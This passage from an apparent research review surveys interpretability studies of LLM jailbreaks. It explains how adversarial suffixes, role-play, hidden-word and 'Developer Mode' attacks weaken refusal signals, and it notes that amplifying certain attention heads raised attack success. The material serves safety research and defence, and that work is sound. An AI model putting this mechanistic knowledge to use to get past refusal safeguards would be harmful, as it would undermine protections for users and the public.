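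The result seems to fit Ilyas and colleagues' theory that classifiers rely on useful but fragile patterns better than the theory that many unrelated features interfere with each other. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, reached a compatible conclusion without tracing circuits. They found that safety classifiers often depend on keywords that happen to correlate with certain labels in the training data, and that performance drops when the distribution of those keywords changes. Reducing this dependence was not enough to make the classifiers robust, because they also had to learn to use the features that matter.

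## Jailbreaks traced to attention heads and information routes

In a chat model, an adversarial suffix sits between the harmful request and the template tokens. Attention heads only read from earlier positions, so the suffix can't change the activations at the request's tokens. It can influence the reply indirectly, through the template tokens, or directly, when the reply's tokens read from it. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested how much the attacks depend on the template tokens.

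### How suffixes capture attention

Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and used attention knockout to stop the template tokens from attending to the suffix. Nearly all the attacks then failed, although the reply's tokens could still attend to the suffix. Most still failed when the researchers also forced the reply to begin affirmatively, so the route from the suffix to the template tokens must affect more than the reply's first few words.

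The knockout shows that these attacks need the route. Ben-Tov and colleagues patched failed attacks and showed that the signal reaching the template tokens is also usually enough to make an attack succeed.

They then measured how strongly each suffix controls this signal, using a dominance score. The attention output at a template token is a sum of contributions from the positions it reads. The score adds up the suffix's contributions and measures how far their sum extends in the direction of the total. As an invented example, suppose the total is (4, 0), with (3, 1) from the suffix and (1, −1) from everything else. The suffix then supplies 3 of the 4 units in the total's direction. Attention weights alone are a poor measure because a position with a large weight may contribute only a short vector.

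GCG suffixes had unusually high dominance, which Ben-Tov and colleagues call hijacking. Suffixes with stronger hijacking were more universal, meaning they worked on more harmful requests besides those used to create them. Strengthening the hijacking made suffixes up to five times as universal in some cases. Weakening it while the model was running cut attack success by at least half, with minimal loss of usefulness on other tasks. Some attacks still succeeded, so either the defence only partly blocks the route or some suffixes also work in another way.

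Two other studies found related changes in attention. *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that the share of attention on the harmful request dropped significantly in four chat models as the search improved the suffix. Because attention weights add up to 1, this drop may occur because the suffix attracts more attention, leaving less for the request. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) reports that suffix tokens tend to become attention sinks, which are tokens that receive disproportionate attention from later positions, as punctuation often does. Amplifying the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276 percent, and weakening it reduced attack success by up to 84 percent.

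### When the adversarial text comes first

*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) used GCG to produce adversarial text that precedes the request. In tests on five models with 100 harmful requests, these prefixes succeeded 10 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the model. Suffixes succeeded 11 to 94 percent of the time, and neither position was better for every model.

In successful suffix attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the later layers gave more attention to the adversarial text. In successful prefix attacks, however, most layers gave more attention to the request than to the adversarial text. The early layers gave the prefix more attention than the later ones did, so examining only the later layers would miss part of its influence. Eddoubi and colleagues report the same trend in the other four models.

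These results don't contradict the knockout experiment, but they limit what it explains. Unlike a suffix, a prefix can change the activations at the request's tokens, because those tokens come after it. It could therefore influence the template tokens through the request, even if they attend little to the prefix directly. Eddoubi and colleagues didn't intervene on this route. They also averaged raw attention weights from the reply's tokens, which is a different measure from dominance at the template tokens. Still, successful prefixes drew less attention than the request in most layers, so the amount of attention adversarial text receives is weak evidence about the cause of a jailbreak unless researchers also intervene on that attention.

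### Refusal heads against continuation heads

Some jailbreaks need no optimised text. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied one that moves a phrase inviting the model to continue. The phrase usually has little effect at the end of the user's message. When it comes after the marker that ends the user's turn, the model treats it as the start of its own reply and more often continues. They suspected that the tendency to continue text, which comes from the model's original training, competes with the later training to refuse.

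They first searched for important heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat with what they call path patching, averaging over 100 samples. By their description, the base run is the one in which the model refuses, and the patch inserts one head's activation from the jailbroken run. Each head's score is

score = KL(refusing run, jailbroken run) − KL(refusing run, patched run)

They interpret a high score as a sign that the patch moves the output back towards refusal. But a patched run that starts from the refusing run has no refusal to restore. If the head has no effect, the patched run stays identical to the refusing run, the last term is zero and the head gets the highest possible score. The formula fits their interpretation only if the patch goes the other way, from the refusing run into the jailbroken one. The table shows this with invented numbers, for a total divergence of 2.0:

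| Head | Score as described | Score with the runs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 2.0 − 0 = 2.0 | 2.0 − 2.0 = 0 |
| Strong effect | 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 |

Deng and colleagues report minor changes for most heads and large changes for a few. This fits the reversed version better, so the mistake may be only in the description. It is also unclear whether later heads stayed frozen. If they could respond, the experiment was activation patching rather than path patching.

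Their main claim doesn't depend on the patching, which they used only to pick ten heads for further tests. They set each head's output to zero during the jailbreak and measured the attack success rate. They called a head a safety head if the rate rose and a continuation head if it fell. They then removed or amplified several heads together. The table gives attack success rates in percent on three sets of harmful requests. The random row averages three groups of randomly chosen heads.

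| Change to Llama-2-7B-Chat | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 26.0 | 58.0 |
| Three safety heads removed | 34.0 | 38.0 | 75.0 |
| Three continuation heads removed | 11.2 | 20.0 | 44.0 |
| Three random heads removed | 15.6 | 25.0 | 58.0 |
| Three safety heads at five times normal strength | 4.4 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Three continuation heads at five times normal strength | 64.2 | 63.0 | 92.0 |

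The removal results partly follow from how Deng and colleagues sorted the heads, which was by the same effect on the same three datasets. Amplification is a more independent test, and amplifying each group changed the success rate in the predicted direction. The table has no random-head control for amplification, but a related experiment does. Deng and colleagues steered the model by combining amplified safety heads with a correction for the continuation heads, which lowered attack success on MaliciousInstruct from 58 to 10 percent. With random heads, the same method lowered it only to 53 percent.

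These heads explain only part of the jailbreak's success, since the attack still worked on 44 percent of the MaliciousInstruct requests with three continuation heads removed. The study also doesn't test whether these heads help the model continue harmless text, so the evidence doesn't fully support the label "continuation head". Deng and colleagues found the same opposition between two groups of heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but they tested only this one type of jailbreak and judged replies of at most 32 tokens.

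### Safety heads with different jobs

A head could support refusal by helping the model recognise harm or by turning that recognition into a refusal. To separate these roles, Deng and colleagues asked the models whether each request was harmful, so that the correct answer to a harmful request was "Yes". They then varied the strength of the safety heads. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench requests that each model identified as harmful:

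| Strength of the safety heads | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 51.5 | 97.1 |
| Normal | 89.0 | 97.1 |
| Three times normal | 94.6 | 92.9 |
| Five times normal | 96.2 | 44.6 |

Removing Llama's safety heads made the model miss many harmful requests, so these heads seem to help it recognise harm. Amplifying them fivefold raised the share of harmless requests that the model called harmful from only 0.2 to 2.0 percent, so they don't simply make it answer "Yes" to everything. Removing Qwen's safety heads had no effect on its judgments, which suggests those heads act after the model has recognised the harm.

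The drop in Qwen at high strengths is harder to interpret. Deng and colleagues attribute it to an excessive tendency to refuse, which interferes with answering "Yes". Multiplying a head's output by five might also disrupt the model in other ways, so the result at zero strength is clearer evidence. Similar effects on attack success don't imply that safety heads have the same function in different models.

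### Following the signal through a whole reply

The 32-token limit could hide failures that start later in a reply. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakScope*, instead tracked whole replies, with seven jailbreak methods and five Llama and Vicuna models. They combined measurements of the model's overall activations with measurements of individual components:

1. Train probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, using 200 pairs such as stealing and protecting personal information, with 30 percent of the pairs held back for testing.
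2. Find the words that best match each end of the probe's direction, such as "Sorry" and "Sure" in Llama-2-7B-Chat.
3. Calculate how much the output of each attention head and MLP layer directly favours "Sorry" over "Sure".
4. Select the components with outstanding scores as signals of refusal or compliance.
5. Repeat the probe and component measurements at every token of the reply.

From about layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the probes were close to 99 percent accurate on the held-out pairs. In roughly the first ten layers, they rated most jailbreaks harmless. In the last layers, they still rated jailbreaks harmless if the request was disguised as a coding task or a nested story, but increasingly rated others harmful. The early-layer result is weak evidence because the probes only become reliable around layer 10. Jailbreaks are also longer and stranger than the plain requests used to train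 the probes, so a probe may respond to something other than harm.

In each model, He and colleagues focused on one head that signals refusal and one that signals compliance. They scaled the refusal head so that 1 is its average on plain harmful requests, and the compliance head so that 1 is its average on harmless ones. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the table shows clear differences between attacks:

| Prompt | Refusal head | Compliance head |
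|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Adversarial suffix (GCG) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Nested story (DeepInception) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Automatically varied role-play (GPTFuzz) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Automatically evolved prompt (AutoDAN) | 0.76 | 0.02 |

The suffix attack left the refusal head at full strength and added a strong compliance signal, while the role-play attack mainly weakened the refusal head. In Vicuna-7B, the refusal head stayed within 2 percent of its normal strength under four of the seven attacks. Although He and colleagues conclude that every attack suppresses refusal and promotes compliance, a jailbreak can apparently succeed by opposing the refusal signal without removing it.

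Across the five models, prompts that the probes scored as more harmless also shifted the two heads more towards compliance, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. This is the evidence He and colleagues use to link changes in the circuit to changes in the overall activations. Some of the correlation is to be expected, because they used the probe's direction to choose the words and the words to choose the heads, and each head's output is part of the residual stream. They also didn't change the heads to test whether the probe's reading or the model's reply would change.

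### Replies that begin with a refusal

Tracking the whole reply is most useful when a model first refuses and then answers. In an AutoDAN example, the refusal head's signal was strong at the start, the probe's reading was on the harmful side, and the model wrote a standard refusal. Later, that signal faded, the probe's reading changed, and the model began to help. In a nested-story example, both measurements from the first token onward resembled those for a harmless request.

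For the same shift in the two heads, prompts whose replies began with a refusal also scored as more harmful on the probes than prompts answered directly. He and colleagues suggest that this mismatch makes the model refuse at first, before its activations move into the region typical of harmless requests. The order of cause and effect is uncertain, since the refusal signal might fade only because the model has finished writing its refusal. Patching the refusal head at the token where the reply switches from refusing to answering could distinguish these explanations.

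### A harm signal that survives the attack

JailbreakScope suggests that jailbreaks work largely by making harmful requests look safe inside the model. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, reached a different conclusion about two of the same models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured how much each attention head contributes to the refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream that earlier work had linked to refusal. Of about 10,000 attack prompts, they kept only those that succeeded on requests the model refused when asked plainly, which left 378 for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

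About 20 heads in each model contributed less to the refusal direction under attack than on the plain request, and more than 60 percent of these were in the first four layers. Another 17 to 19 heads, mostly in the middle layers, contributed more under attack. Yin and colleagues traced both changes to the attack text, which had opposite effects on the two groups, while the request's own tokens affected both groups similarly. The opposite effects partly result from how they chose the groups.

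The interventions are stronger evidence. When Yin and colleagues reduced the refusal signal in eight of the early heads, Llama-3 complied with 95 percent of plain harmful requests and Llama-2 with 82 percent. Doing the same to about 20 random heads gave only 4 and 10 percent. Suppressing the early heads is therefore enough to cause a failure like a jailbreak. They don't claim that real attacks always work this way. Showing that they do would require restoring the signal in these heads during an attack and checking whether the refusal returns.

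In their account, the model can retain a signal of harm in its middle layers and still answer. This fits He and colleagues' figures for adversarial suffixes, where the refusal head stayed at full strength, better than it fits He and colleagues' general conclusion. The studies may also disagree because they use different measures, since a probe for harmful requests and a direction for refusal don't necessarily capture the same thing.

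### One route or several

Ben-Tov, Deng and He and their colleagues all describe models that can still produce a refusal signal under attack. Cutting the suffix's route restores refusals, and so does amplifying the safety heads. But Deng and colleagues' jailbreak can't use the route that Ben-Tov and colleagues found. Its text comes after the template tokens, which can't attend to it, so it doesn't change their activations. The competition must therefore take place at later positions, and a defence that only protects the template tokens would probably not stop this attack.

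The studies also point to different heads, even in the same model. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Yin and colleagues found most of the suppressed heads in the earliest layers, while Deng and colleagues found the most influential heads in the middle and late layers, and He and colleagues found theirs in the later layers. Different methods could explain much of this disagreement. He and colleagues measured only direct contributions to the output, so an early head that affects the output only through later heads would score close to zero. Yin and colleagues traced a direction backwards from a middle layer and didn't examine the late heads in that analysis. The three sets of heads could belong to successive stages of one process, but nobody has yet tested the connections between them with path patching.

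It is also unclear whether a few components or many cause a jailbreak. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compared graphs for 30 pairs of plain and attacked prompts. The more an attack changed the strength of the paths from early features to the output, the more likely it was to succeed (r = 0.46). Three other measures did not predict success. But only four of the 30 attacks succeeded, so the correlation depends on very few cases. In each of those four, removing the three most important newly active features did not stop the attack. The study attributes this to effects spread over many features that can compensate for one another. A small group of heads could still have a large effect, because one head can carry many features.

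## Jailbreaks explained by dictionary features

Finding the attention heads behind a jailbreak doesn't show which signals the attack changed. Researchers disagree about whether jailbreaks suppress the model's representation of harm or leave it intact and prevent refusal in some other way. A monitor that reads this representation would catch only the second kind of attack.

### Does the model still recognise harm?

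The dispute grew out of work on the refusal direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* finds this direction by subtracting a chat model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones. Removing the direction from their activations made models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely stop refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless instructions too. But a model usually refuses the harmful instructions and answers the harmless ones, so the direction could represent harm, the decision to refuse or a mixture of both.

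Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found evidence that jailbreaks weaken a model's internal representation of a request's harmfulness. They tested 25 types of jailbreak on four chat models. To find a direction for harmfulness in each model's activations, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with mostly the same words, then averaged the difference in activations at the end of the request. In most of the models, the activations for successful jailbreaks pointed much less in this direction than those for the plain requests.

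However, the size of the drop in the harm reading did not predict how often a jailbreak succeeded. Poems and distracting side tasks lowered the reading most, yet poems succeeded only 33 percent of the time on Vicuna 13B. A role-play attack barely lowered the reading in Qwen 14B but succeeded 97 percent of the time. Ball and colleagues call their evidence correlational and suggest that some jailbreaks work differently.

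They also computed a vector for each type of jailbreak by subtracting the activations for plain requests from those for the jailbroken versions. Removing one type's vector during other types of attack usually restored refusal. On average, at most 14 percent of previously successful attacks still worked, compared with 57 to 71 percent after removing a random vector. The vectors resembled one another, with most cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6.

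Some of the similarity between these vectors is automatic because they are all differences from the same plain requests. If the average activations for the plain requests and for two jailbreaks were mutually perpendicular and equally long, the two difference vectors would still have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Removing any of these vectors also moves the activation back towards that of a plain request, which the model refuses. The results therefore suggest a common mechanism, but they only show that the attacks can be undone in a similar way.

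There is also evidence that jailbroken models still recognise harm. Kumar and Ahuja cite a 2023 study by Andy Zou and colleagues in which the model accurately represented the request as harmful in 90 percent of successful jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues point out that the study covered only two types of jailbreak. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues later found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing their judgement of harm. A model could also refuse an instruction it judged harmless.

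According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Zhao and colleagues took the harmfulness direction from the request and the refusal direction from the template tokens after it. This may explain part of the disagreement, because Ball and colleagues measured harm at the tag that ends the request, where the model also seems to represent its decision to refuse. When they averaged over all tokens, the drop in harmfulness was smaller in every model except one. *HARC* (2026) finds that the two directions also diverge by layer in Llama-3.1-8B, most of all in the late layers.

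If jailbreaks work by suppressing the model's harm signal, restoring that signal should bring back the refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tests this on two models with an attack in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. Restoring the harm direction raised the refusal rate by 34 percentage points more than a random change of the same size in one model, and by 17 points more in the other. Replacing the entire activation restored refusal every time, but so did a control that used the activation from a harmless request, so these refusals came from disrupting the model rather than restoring the harm signal. Suppression of the harm signal therefore seems to explain part of this attack's success, but not all of it.

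### Separating harm features from refusal features

An average direction can mix several signals, which a dictionary might separate. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, using the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and public dictionaries of the residual stream. They first kept the features in each layer that were closest to the refusal direction, then used attribution patching to pick those that most affected the start of a refusal. Without the first step, attribution patching often returned irrelevant features, because it only measured the effect on one output token.

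The researchers repeated the search for seven categories of harmful request. They found seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama that appeared in every category, and called these refusal features. They called the rest harm features because these seemed to respond to particular subjects, such as violence or drugs. Suppressing the refusal features made the models comply more often than suppressing the harm features did, even when the harm features came from the same category as the request.

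Yeo and colleagues then suppressed the harm features and measured the refusal features at the template tokens. They also compared disguised harmful requests with versions that GPT-4o had rewritten to make the harm explicit, keeping only cases where the model refused the explicit version. The table shows how far each group of features fell:

| Comparison | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
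| Refusal features, after suppressing harm features | 48% | 51% |
| Refusal features, after suppressing random features | 5% | 19% |
| Refusal features, in successful jailbreaks | 73% | 40% |
| Harm features, in successful jailbreaks | 49% | 10% |
| Refusal features, in failed jailbreaks | 18% | 10% |
| Harm features, in failed jailbreaks | 30% | 5% |

The first two rows are good evidence that harm features drive refusal features, especially since the random set was 100 times as large. The third and fourth rows suggest that the answer to the dispute depends on the model. In Gemma, successful jailbreaks roughly halved the harm features, as expected if the attack hides the harm. In Llama, the harm features hardly changed while the refusal features fell by 40 percent, so the attack seems to have weakened the link between recognising harm and refusing.

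Another of their experiments, run for a different purpose, points to the same conclusion. They trained linear probes on plain harmful and harmless requests, then tested whether the probes would label successful jailbreaks harmless, as the models had apparently done. A probe on Llama's raw activations labelled 97 percent of the jailbreaks harmful, while the corresponding probe for Gemma labelled only 48 percent harmful. However, the test included no harmless requests, so a probe that labelled everything harmful would have scored about as well as the one for Llama.

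The label "harm feature" also calls for some caution. Yeo and colleagues chose these features for their closeness to the refusal direction and called them harm features because the features did not appear in every category. Their search would have missed a feature that represents harm but points in an unrelated direction.

They also studied suffixes, but GCG rarely worked on these two models, so they used readable suffixes that present the request as fiction or satire. These lowered the refusal features by 72 percent in Gemma and 35 percent in Llama. In one Gemma example, a single word that framed the request as fiction caused most of the drop. After that word, suppressing the harm features made little difference, which suggests the word had already cut off their influence.

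### Features that become active when others are removed

Twenty features per prompt may miss much of what supports refusal. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, ran a broader search on the same two models, in three stages:

1. Collect features close to the refusal direction, adding more until disabling them makes the model comply with a given harmful prompt.
2. Prune the set by testing small groups of features and discarding those that barely affect the probability of the opening "I".
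3. Look for further features that interact with the remaining ones, using a factorisation machine, a statistical model that estimates the joint effect of every pair of features.

The second stage yielded 110 features for Llama and 2,538 for Gemma across 861 harmful prompts. Disabling them made Llama comply with 70 percent of the prompts and Gemma with 33 percent. Disabling equal numbers of random active features made Llama comply with none of the prompts and Gemma with only five.

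Many of the selected features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on the prompts where they were supposed to matter. Leaving them out of the intervention still reduced the number of prompts on which it worked, from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Prakash and colleagues conclude that disabling the active features switches on dormant ones that partly replace them, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. An analysis of only the active features would therefore miss some of what supports refusal.

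In Llama, however, 74 percent of these dormant features became active on system tokens, almost all of them on the marker that begins the text. The marker comes before the request, so its activations can't depend on whether the request is harmful. Features that switch on there may be a side effect of the intervention rather than a second safety mechanism. But strengthening such features at the first token made Gemma describe meditation as potentially harmful, and strengthening them further made it refuse to discuss the subject.

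The features' meanings were even less clear. Most of the second-stage features had descriptions about programming or punctuation, and only some concerned harm or violence. Prakash and colleagues also sorted Llama's features by the types of harmful request that activated them, then asked three people to do the same using the features' descriptions and the examples that activated them most strongly. The two sets of labels agreed only 13 percent of the time. The interventions show that these features affect refusal, but their descriptions would poorly explain why a model refused.

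### LOCA: patching one feature at one token

These studies search for features that matter across many prompts. LOCA, which Kumar and Ahuja introduced in 2026, is instead meant to explain why a single jailbreak succeeded. It searches for the fewest feature changes that make the model refuse again, and uses the refused version of the same request to set the size of each change.

The jailbroken prompt is the base run and the plain request is the source run. LOCA matches the template tokens one to one and repeats or skips tokens of the plain request to fit the jailbreak. Matching the request's tokens at random worked equally well, which surprised Kumar and Ahuja. They suggest that most tokens of a harmful request carry a similar safety signal. LOCA can therefore identify where in the jailbreak a change helps, but not which word of the plain request supplied the missing signal.

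The next step is to score every possible patch. Let v be a dictionary feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and let h_base and h_source be the activations at two matched tokens. LOCA measures the KL divergence between the first-token probabilities of the refusing run and those of the jailbroken run, and estimates how much a patch would change it:

score = (gradient of the KL divergence · v) × ((h_source − h_base) · v)

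The first factor measures how sensitive the output is to the feature at that token, and the second measures how much the activation along the feature's direction differs between the runs. Suppose, for example, that v = (0.6, 0.8), h_base = (1, 0) and h_source = (0, 1). The base and source activations have components of 0.6 and 0.8 along v, a difference of 0.2. If the gradient is (−3, −4), its dot product with v is −5, so the score is −5 × 0.2 = −1 and the patch should lower the divergence by about 1. The patch adds 0.2 × v to the base activation, giving (1.12, 0.16), and leaves the part perpendicular to v unchanged.

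LOCA then repeats these steps within one layer:

1. Score every feature at every token of the request and the template.
2. Patch the feature and token with the most negative score.
3. Run the rest of the model, recompute the gradient with this patch in place and score everything again.
4. Stop when the model refuses or after a fixed number of patches.

Repeating the scoring matters because patches interact. If two patches supply the same missing signal, both can score well at first, but applying one may make the other useless. A list ranked only once would include both.

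The formula ignores curvature, as attribution patching does, so it can be inaccurate for large changes. Jailbreak pairs differ a lot, but each LOCA patch changes only one direction at one token. Across 28,000 patches on Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted and actual changes in KL divergence had a correlation of 0.81. The errors were largest in layer 3, the earliest layer tested, where the most computation remains before the output.

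### How few patches restore a refusal

Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on jailbreaks made with 35 methods, using pairs where the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbreak. They allowed up to 20 patches and used four measures, all based on the first output token:

- **Minimal patches:** how many patches it takes before the most likely first token is the one that began the original refusal.
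- **Refusal rate:** how often the first token matches after all the patches.
- **KL area:** the average KL divergence from the refusing run as patches accumulate.
- **Logit-difference area:** the same for the logit of the original refusal's first token.

The table shows roughly where LOCA began to restore refusals reliably in each model:

| Model | Layer | Average patches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 6 to 8 |
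| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 36 | 9 |

In Llama, LOCA restored the first token of the refusal in every case by layer 7. By comparison, work with the refusal direction usually steers every token of the prompt, which can mean 50 to 200 changes. Kumar and Ahuja also adapted two earlier methods of choosing features, including the one Yeo and colleagues used, but these usually failed even after 20 patches. The comparison somewhat favours LOCA, because it directly optimises one of the measures and the earlier methods were designed for other purposes.

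Tests of two simpler versions on Gemma-2-2B help explain why LOCA did better. One averaged the gradient over all tokens and ranked the patches once. The other kept a separate gradient for each token but also ranked the patches once. Full LOCA did better than both on every measure. Averaging is a particular problem for jailbreaks because a change that matters at one template token can disappear in an average over several hundred tokens of role-play.

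The tokens that LOCA selected also changed with depth. In layer 3 of Llama, most were in the user's prompt, and neither words nor punctuation were favored. By layer 15, most were template tokens or punctuation marks in the prompt. Gemma-2-2B showed a similar shift. This suggests that early layers collect evidence from the prompt, and that the evidence gradually moves to the tokens just before the reply. Attacks that hijack attention at the template tokens would interfere with the last part of this process.

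### Two patches and what they mean

Kumar and Ahuja explain one jailbreak in detail. An attack called AutoDAN told Llama that it was operating in a special "Developer Mode", and the model then answered a request about acquiring weapons illegally. In layer 11, two patches restored the refusal:

| Token | Feature's usual meaning | Change | KL divergence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "assistant", in the template | Harmful requests | +1.50 | 0.77 |
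| A closing bracket and full stop in the prompt | Requests to write code | −1.48 | 0.04 |

They interpreted the jailbreak as weakening a signal of harm and also making the request look like an ordinary programming task. This is more specific than finding a lower reading on the refusal direction, because the second change concerns neither harm nor refusal.

The same jailbreak was much harder to explain in layer 3, where LOCA needed five patches. The first weakened a feature for generic text with no clear pattern. Others weakened features for newsletters and website cookies, and for descriptions of chemical companies. The last patch strengthened a feature that usually responds to harmless questions, yet this patch made the model refuse. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread this feature. They say that interpreting the early layers is slow and error-prone, and they largely blame the dictionaries.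 They found Llama easier to interpret than Gemma 2, perhaps because the Llama dictionary's training data included chats.

Part of the difficulty may be that LOCA patches an activation by changing how far it extends along a feature's direction, and dictionary directions overlap. In the two-dimensional dictionary used earlier, the activation (1.2, 1.6) contains only the feature d3, but it extends 1.2 along d1. A patch along d1 could therefore change the activation even if d1 was inactive in both runs, and d1's label would then be misleading.

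The large number of candidate patches is another reason for caution. The Llama dictionary has more than 125,000 features and the AutoDAN prompt has several hundred tokens, so each step chooses from tens of millions of patches. Some may lower the KL divergence for reasons unrelated to how the jailbreak worked. Taking the values from a real refusal limits this problem, but *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* shows why controls are still necessary.

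LOCA's first-token measure is also a weakness. When the refusal and the harmful answer begin with the same word, the divergence is small from the start, so LOCA has little to reduce. Kumar and Ahuja suggest using the first few tokens instead.

### A refusal that came too late

LOCA needs a refused version of the prompt, whereas an attribution graph can explain a single run. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used such a graph to study a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt hid a dangerous word in the first letters of the words in a harmless phrase, then asked the model to put the letters together and explain how to make what they spelled. The model wrote the word, began to answer and only then refused.

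The graph suggests that two things combined to cause this. First, the model recognised the word too late. Features for the individual letters each contributed to spelling it, but the model did not combine them into a representation of the dangerous object beforehand, and could read it as an ordinary word only after writing it. Second, the model had by then begun to follow the instruction, and was pulled towards finishing a grammatical sentence. It refused when it began a new sentence.

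This is the reverse of a reply that refuses at first and then helps, and it doesn't fit either side of the dispute well. The model didn't detect the harm at first. It apparently did a moment later, but it kept answering until the end of the sentence. A reading at the last template token would have captured only the first stage. The account covers only one prompt, and Prakash and colleagues don't consider it definitive.

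### Reading a meaningless suffix

A person can read a prompt with a hidden word and see the trick, but most GCG suffixes look like random text. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) tried to interpret such suffixes without a sparse autoencoder. They chose 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts related to AI safety, such as honesty and deception, and had language models write roughly 2 million short stories illustrating them. Each pair's direction is the difference between the average activations on its two sets of stories. The meaning of each direction is therefore known from the start, but the method can only find concepts that the researchers chose in advance.

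They read these directions at the last template token, before the model began its reply, with and without the suffix. Across three chat models, the suffixes moved the activations towards concepts such as generating harmful content, disclosing secrets and pursuing a substitute for the real goal. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests written in code. The suffixes therefore changed how the models represented the prompt.

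Steering against the shifted directions provides some causal evidence that the attacks depend on something these directions capture. It lowered Qwen3-8B's average harmfulness score (on a scale of 0 to 1) from 0.527 to 0.079, compared with 0.377 for random directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from 0.340 to 0.201, compared with 0.332 for random directions.

The names of these directions are less certain. "Generating harmful content" may only describe what the model is about to do, which would make it a result of the jailbreak rather than its cause. The coded-request direction might respond to how strange the suffix looks. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a high reading can come from a nearby or correlated direction. They also chose all the concepts for their relevance to safety and alignment, so the largest shifts were likely to have names related to safety or alignment.

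### One mechanism or many

The evidence seems to fit the idea that refusal has a shared final stage, which jailbreaks can disrupt in many ways. In Yeo and colleagues' study, a few refusal features matter for all seven categories of harm, and moving activations back towards those for a plain request stops very different jailbreaks. The processing before that stage varies more. Attacks can hide the harm, weaken its influence on refusal, make a request look like a programming task or delay recognition of the harm until the model has begun to answer. Kumar and Ahuja cite two other studies that found different mechanisms for different jailbreak strategies.

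Even the final stage is probably not a single direction. *Minionese* describes work by Tom Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions able to control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made because a request is unsafe, too vague, or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind has its own direction, but steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Sparse autoencoders reveal a core of shared features and others specific to each kind that shape how the model words its refusal.

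A single direction can therefore control refusal without explaining why a particular jailbreak succeeded. Local explanations such as LOCA's are better suited to that question, but Kumar and Ahuja interpret only one jailbreak in detail. Running the method on hundreds of attacks and counting how often each feature recurs would show whether jailbreaks fall into a few types or nearly every one needs its own explanation.

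## Testing whether the located cause is the real one

A patch that restores a refusal shows that changing a certain signal can make the model refuse. The jailbreak may still have worked by changing some other signal. Researchers can check for mistakes of this kind with several tests, each of which catches a different error:

| Test | Procedure | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Keep the supposed cause and replace everything else | The explanation leaves out something the behaviour needs |
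| Necessity | Replace the supposed cause and keep everything else | The component can produce the behaviour, but the model doesn't depend on it |
| Completeness | Disable the same component in the circuit and in the whole model, then compare | Components outside the circuit do the same job |
| Random components | Repeat the intervention on random components | Any disturbance of that size would have the same effect |
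| New prompts | Use prompts that played no part in the search | The components fit the original prompts only by chance |
| New attack types | Use other kinds of jailbreak | The explanation covers only one kind of attack |

Random controls matter most when a search has many candidates, as with LOCA's tens of millions of possible patches. Partly random dictionaries serve as controls for feature labels.

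### When part of a circuit scores perfectly

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that their score for path patching measures sufficiency, not completeness. They illustrate this with a majority vote of identical components. Suppose five components each vote to refuse or to answer, the model follows the majority, and all five vote to refuse a plain harmful request. A researcher proposes that components 1, 2 and 3 explain the refusal. Replacing the values of the other two with values from a jailbroken run doesn't change the outcome, because three votes to refuse are still a majority. The hypothesis explains 100 percent of the effect, but so would any of the ten possible groups of three. Components 1, 2 and 3 even pass the necessity test, because the model answers if all three change their votes.

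The error appears when the researcher changes only component 1's vote. The whole model still refuses, because four votes to refuse remain. In the circuit, components 4 and 5 already vote to answer, so only two votes to refuse remain and the circuit answers. This matters for explaining jailbreaks, because an attack that changes the votes of components 3, 4 and 5 would succeed even though a researcher watching only components 1, 2 and 3 would see two of three votes for refusal.

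Real components are seldom identical, but much the same thing happens when several correlated signals feed a function that levels off, such as a sigmoid. A group of signals with most of the total weight usually brings the function close to its limit, so adding the rest barely improves the score.

### Heads that take over

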